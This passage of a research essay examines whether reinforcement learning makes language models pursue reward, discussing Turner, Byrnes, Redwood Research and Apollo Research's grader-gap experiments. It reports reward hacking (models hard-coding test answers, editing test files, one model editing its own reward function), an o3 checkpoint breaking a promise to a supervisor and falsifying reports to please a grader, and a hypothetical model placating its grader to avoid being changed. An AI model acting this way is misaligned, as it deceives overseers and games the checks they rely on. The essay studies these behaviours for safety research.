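Some of the differences described here distinguish deep networks from lookup tables more than from brains, because animals generalise too. Amo and colleagues found that experienced mice responded to a new odour almost from the start, and neuroscientists have long built generalisation into their models. *SSCC TD*, for example, is a TD model of conditioning in which two stimuli share some elements, so learning about one changes the response to the other. A defender of the dopamine comparison can therefore accept the points about shared weights and argue that they make the brain and the network more alike.

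The lack of a critic is a more serious difference, but a network might develop its own. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report units that track value and units that track something like a TD error, and call the second kind "dopamine neurons".

To look for value in a language model, researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity. The probe learned by TD to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. After the researchers removed its least important inputs, it did about as well with less than 1 per cent of the units as with all of them. Before the model had written a word, the probe was scored on pairs of questions, one the model would get right and one it would get wrong. It gave the first a higher score about 67 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and the length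 of the question alone achieved 62. For one of the four models tested, length beat the probe on both sets of questions.

Next, they switched off the top 1 per cent of value units in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. They also tested one layer on other tasks, and found that reasoning suffered but recall of facts hardly changed.

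To estimate the error signal, the researchers split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer many times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct endings estimated the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next served as the TD error. A second probe could predict the larger changes from a small set of units. One unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake. When the probe chose the best of four possible next paragraphs at each stage, accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent, against 66.1 per cent for a random choice.

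Xu and colleagues call the switching-off experiments preliminary and name two possible problems. Probes trained on different answers might pick out different units. The chosen units might also just have unusually large activity, so that removing them would do damage whatever they represented. The second problem is a real worry for the most dramatic results.

If the findings hold up completely, they would show that the model contains information about how well its answer is going, as a good problem-solver naturally might. They would not show that this signal trains the model. In the brain, dopamine bursts are thought to change connections between neurons, and silencing them at a cue reduced what rats learned. The model's weights were fixed while the researchers recorded from it, so its "dopamine neurons" were not training it. The researchers, not the model, also defined the error that the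 second probe learned to predict.

It also would not follow that the model acts to make the value signal high. A weather forecaster tracks the chance of rain without trying to bring it about. The loss of accuracy shows that the model needs these units to solve problems, but accuracy would fall just as much if the model used them only to detect mistakes. In CoinRun, the critic's values could be read directly, and the actor still ran past the place where they were highest.

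A more direct experiment would change the value units' activity while the model was choosing between two equally good options. If raising that activity whenever the model considered one option made it choose that option, the units would at least guide its choices. Researchers would still have to find out what the units respond to when a correct answer lacks the usual signs of being correct, or a wrong answer has them.

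## Whether training can make reward itself the goal

Corners, keys and tags became proxies because they correlated with reward in training. The reward signal itself correlates with reward more closely than anything else, so it might seem the most likely proxy. An agent that had adopted the reward signal as its goal would try to get a high score from whatever does the scoring, and would abandon the task if it found an easier way to get that score.

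### Reward as a reinforcer

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. To qualify, for example, an agent trained to eat pizza would have to choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a can, and presses a button to reward it each time. Just before the reward, the robot's network was processing information about rubbish, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens the links that lead from seeing rubbish to grabbing it. If the network was not representing the button at the time, training could not strengthen any link from the button to the robot's actions. The robot may later learn how the button works, but Turner asks why it would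 then want to press it, since no past reward has connected that knowledge to its actions.

One could reply that an early agent might happen to think "this will bring reward", and that training would strengthen the thought. Turner answers that an agent in a blue room might equally happen to think "this will lead to a blue wall". He sees no more cause to worry about the first thought than the second until someone gives a reason to expect thoughts about reward in particular.

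Another reply is that some learning methods have been proven to always arrive at the best policy, so an agent trained with one would eventually go and get an extremely rewarding drug, even from the other side of the world. But the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

He later added that the essay concerns agents that learn a policy directly from reward, using methods such as PPO, without planning with a model of the world. He never ruled out that reward could become a goal. Some people seem to care about reward, and he thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This preference is hard to reconcile with his position if pleasure is anything like reward, a question he leaves open.

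### Whether cheating counts against Turner

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheat. For example, a model asked for a program that passes certain tests may write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Many people took such cases as proof that Turner was wrong. In December 2025 he replied that "reward hacking" was being used for two different things. The first is finding an unintended way to satisfy the task as specified, which describes nearly all the known cases. The second is trying to maximise the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the code that computes it, and only this would contradict his essay.

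In a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others at Anthropic, a version of Claude that had learned easier kinds of cheating was able to edit its own reward function. It did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, and Turner counts this result as evidence for his view.

The distinction is real but hard to apply. Some models have learned to pass tests by rewriting the test files. Those files determine the model's reward, so they are arguably part of the process that issues it. Editing them therefore looks more like tampering than printing a memorised answer does. But the edit alone doesn't reveal the motive, because a model could have learned it as a habit. Turner thinks even a written remark such as "to get higher reward, I should do this" is ambiguous, and he said researchers had no reliable way to test why a model acts as it does.

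Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he expected agents to acquire other goals before they knew anything about reward, just as people love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and cheating before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that training won't produce one unless someone tries to make one.

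### Agents that can plan to get the signal

Steven Byrnes argues that an agent that plans with a model of the world can learn that it can obtain the reward signal, and come to pursue it. For example, suppose the robot's critic scores imagined outcomes by two features of equal strength, "rubbish in the can" and "button pressed". The two always occurred together in training, so they share the credit equally and each ends up worth 0.5. When the robot imagines pressing the button with no rubbish in the can, its critic scores the outcome at 0.5, even though this has never happened.

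If pressing is much less work than collecting rubbish, the robot may try it. It then receives the full reward of 1, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the value of the button rises. With enough experience of pressing both with and without rubbish in the can, the weights settle at 1 for the button and 0 for the rubbish. The same continued learning that would teach the CoinRun agent that the wall is worthless teaches the robot that the rubbish is worthless.

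Turner argues that an agent that can foresee this would avoid it. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would realise that pressing the button would change its goals and make it stop clearing rubbish, so it would leave the button alone, much as a person stays away from an addictive drug. His colleague Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its goals. Turner's argument only works if the robot already cares mainly about rubbish when it first understands the button. He more or less accepts this, since he advises keeping the button out of reach until then.

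De Font Reaulx proposed a different account in 2026, in which reward signals are evidence about a quantity that the mind represents as its target. An agent that knowingly faked the signal would then gain nothing, just as holding a thermometer over a candle doesn't warm the room. This would explain how an agent could pursue what reward measures without wanting the signal itself. But the agent's behaviour would still depend on which quantity it had inferred. A grader's scores are better evidence of what the grader likes than of how good the work is, so an agent trained on them might learn to pursue the grader's approval.

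### Motives that score well everywhere

The arguments so far concern what happens inside one agent at the moment of reward. Another approach is to consider which motives would survive training, however they arose. Turner questioned a crude version of this, in which training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. He points out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people do not make that their goal. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

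Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more careful version in 2025, called the behavioural selection model. In this model, the likelihood of a motive after training depends on how likely it was before training and on how strongly the behaviour it produces causes training to preserve that motive. They use "motive" to mean a description that predicts what the system does, and make no claim about the system's inner workings.

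Suppose three models do equally well in training. One tries to do what users want, another tries to please the grader, and a third pleases the grader to avoid being changed, so that it can carry out its own plans later. Selection favours none of them, so the outcome depends on which motive was most likely before selection. Now suppose 1 in 20 coding tasks has a faulty test that rejects correct programs. The model that serves users scores 0.95 on average, while a model that works out what each test accepts can score 1. These grading mistakes make selection favour pleasing the grader.

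The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without considering it. In this model, more varied training makes the reasoning more likely to become dominant, and enough variety can make this happen even if the reasoning is very rare at the start.

For example, suppose each training step on a task multiplies the weight of every pattern that works there by 1.1, and each task gets 20 steps. A habit that works on only one task grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. With ten tasks, a general pattern that works on all of them grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Even if the general pattern starts a million times rarer than each habit, it ends up about 28 times more common. With a single task, both would grow equally and the general pattern would stay a million times rarer.

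Turner anticipated this in 2022. He granted that training on a broad set of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, but added that it would reinforce doing the rewarded activities just as strongly. "Work out what the user wants and do it" is also a general pattern, and if the graders never made mistakes, training would strengthen it as fast as "work out what gets rewarded and do it". Training on varied tasks therefore discourages narrow habits, but doesn't by itself favour reward over the intended goal.

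*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of simple motives that would all do as well as possible in training, and that there is no special reason to expect it to emerge rather than one of the others. The paper also mentions inoculation prompting, a way to help the intended motives compete. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that a model that does what it is told can score as well as one that cares only about the score.

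### Measuring what training selects

These arguments rest on quantities that researchers can sometimes measure. Suppose a training update multiplies the probability of each possible answer by some factor w, and each answer has a score s for a trait, such as 1 if the model reasons about its grader and 0 if it doesn't. The average level T of the trait then changes by the covariance of the two:

ΔT = Cov(w, s)

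If 1 answer in 10 contains such reasoning, and the update makes those answers 1.5 times as probable, the covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.05. The share of answers containing the reasoning therefore rises from 10 to 15 per cent. This calculation uses a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to repeated updates with GRPO, a training method that compares answers within a group. In one experiment, a trait that played no part in the reward still spread when it was correlated with the quality of the model's actions, and the equation tracked its level very closely. So if a model talks about its grader more and more during training, this may be because such talk is common in answers that succeed for other reasons, not because the talk itself earns reward.

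Training could not change the level of the trait when no available action displayed it. The same limit applies to thoughts about reward in Turner's robot. A language model could already write about its grader before reinforcement learning began, so the limit does not apply to it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces trait selection decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. People have mostly argued about this question without numbers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote the paper with co-authors including Shlegeris and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research hopes that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait once they know which pressure produces it. If reward-seeking increases, for example, developers would benefit from knowing how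 much of the increase comes from graders that accept bad work, because they can repair those graders.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A model that serves users and a model that pleases its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguish the two by changing what models believe about the grader. They count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

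The researchers trained models to predict the text of thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that took the chosen belief for granted. The documents described what the grader liked but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models are suspicious of such statements. In some trials a model treated the stated preference as a trap, and in another it sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

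Most of the beliefs concerned Python programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a comprehension, which is more compact. Early attempts described one party's preference at a time, and failed. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, and then read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

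The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader (G) prefers a feature f and another party (D) prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D the opposite − rate of f when D prefers f and G the opposite

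If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be 0 for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed the other party. The other party was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a comparison, a fictional EU law.

### Checking the method

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, and note that the original model already leaned that way. But a method biased towards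 the grader would produce the same result, so comparing the gap across two versions of a model gives better evidence than the size of any one gap.

Redwood Research supplied versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood Research's independent impression that the Kimi model was slower to start seeking reward. But the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model made by another company.

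The invented documents did not mention editing test files. If the models had learned only to edit those files, they would have had little reason to start writing the kind of lists they believed a grader liked. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the training taught a broader tendency to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same team, stresses that cheating and reward-seeking need not go together. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeker can behave impeccably as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

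### The gap over one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies with different beliefs and gave them 14 coding tests.

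On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps changed much less when users, leadership and EU law were set against one another, so the model had not simply become more responsive to what it read about authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and one other test, but smaller on two others, where the evidence was mixed.

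The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by using it. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

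| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87 per cent does not show that they taught it to lie. The other set of documents caused the large change by making the model keep its word, apparently because it believed that the grader would reward this. In the early checkpoint, both sets reduced the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. In a second test, where the model had to falsify reports to succeed, the difference between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

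In one trial, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest answer, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, and most of their evidence comes from the models' actions rather than their writing.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, but it comes from a single run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get the method working, had warned that a negative result might only mean that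 the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs. Olmo's training may also have differed from o3's in ways that affected the result.

### What a large gap leaves open

A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance because a model that scores badly gets retrained. The grader gap would be the same in both cases, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish them. The difference would show only once the grader had no power over the model. A model that had sought approval to protect another goal would then have no further reason to seek it, while one that valued approval itself might keep seeking it.

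A milder possibility is that the model treats the grader's criteria as the definition of a correct answer, as a student might learn to write dates in the examiner's preferred format. The contrast with users and leadership rules out that it was just serving them, but it may still have thought the task was to produce what the grader accepts. The broken promises are harder to explain this way, because in the trial described above the model recognised that it was deceiving its supervisor. However, none of these tests gave the model a choice between the signal and the task, as Turner's definition requires, and a model with a very large grader gap could still never alter its reward function.

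### Knowledge about graders

The experiment comes close to the test for reward-seeking proposed at the start, because the models' behaviour changed before any further training on reward. They learned about the grader by predicting text, and during that training they received no reward for comprehension or for keeping a promise.

A value learned by TD would not change in this way, just as the lever's value would not fall when the rat learned to associate the sugar with illness. A reward-seeking model is more like a goal-tracking rat, which stops visiting the food tray when it has eaten enough pellets, than a sign-tracking rat, whose dopamine response moved to the cue. Both the model and the goal-tracking rat act on what they currently expect from the outcome.

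The TD error also moves in the wrong direction. It moves to earlier events, whereas a reward-seeker looks ahead to the grader's verdict, which comes after the answer is complete. The thought "this will pass" comes before the verdict and predicts it, so it may well gain value as a tone does. But, as with the tone, that value would not depend on a travelling error, and models trained without a critic have no such error. In every case, the model must first be able to think about graders, an ability it gets mostly from reading.

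Models also seem to use such knowledge when they don't mention it. Højmark and colleagues describe tests by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers pushed this activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

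Because a reward-seeker acts on beliefs, it can also be wrong about whether anyone is grading it. A deployed model with frozen weights receives no reward for anything it does. The late o3 checkpoint also received no reward in the promise test, but it still kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about the grader.
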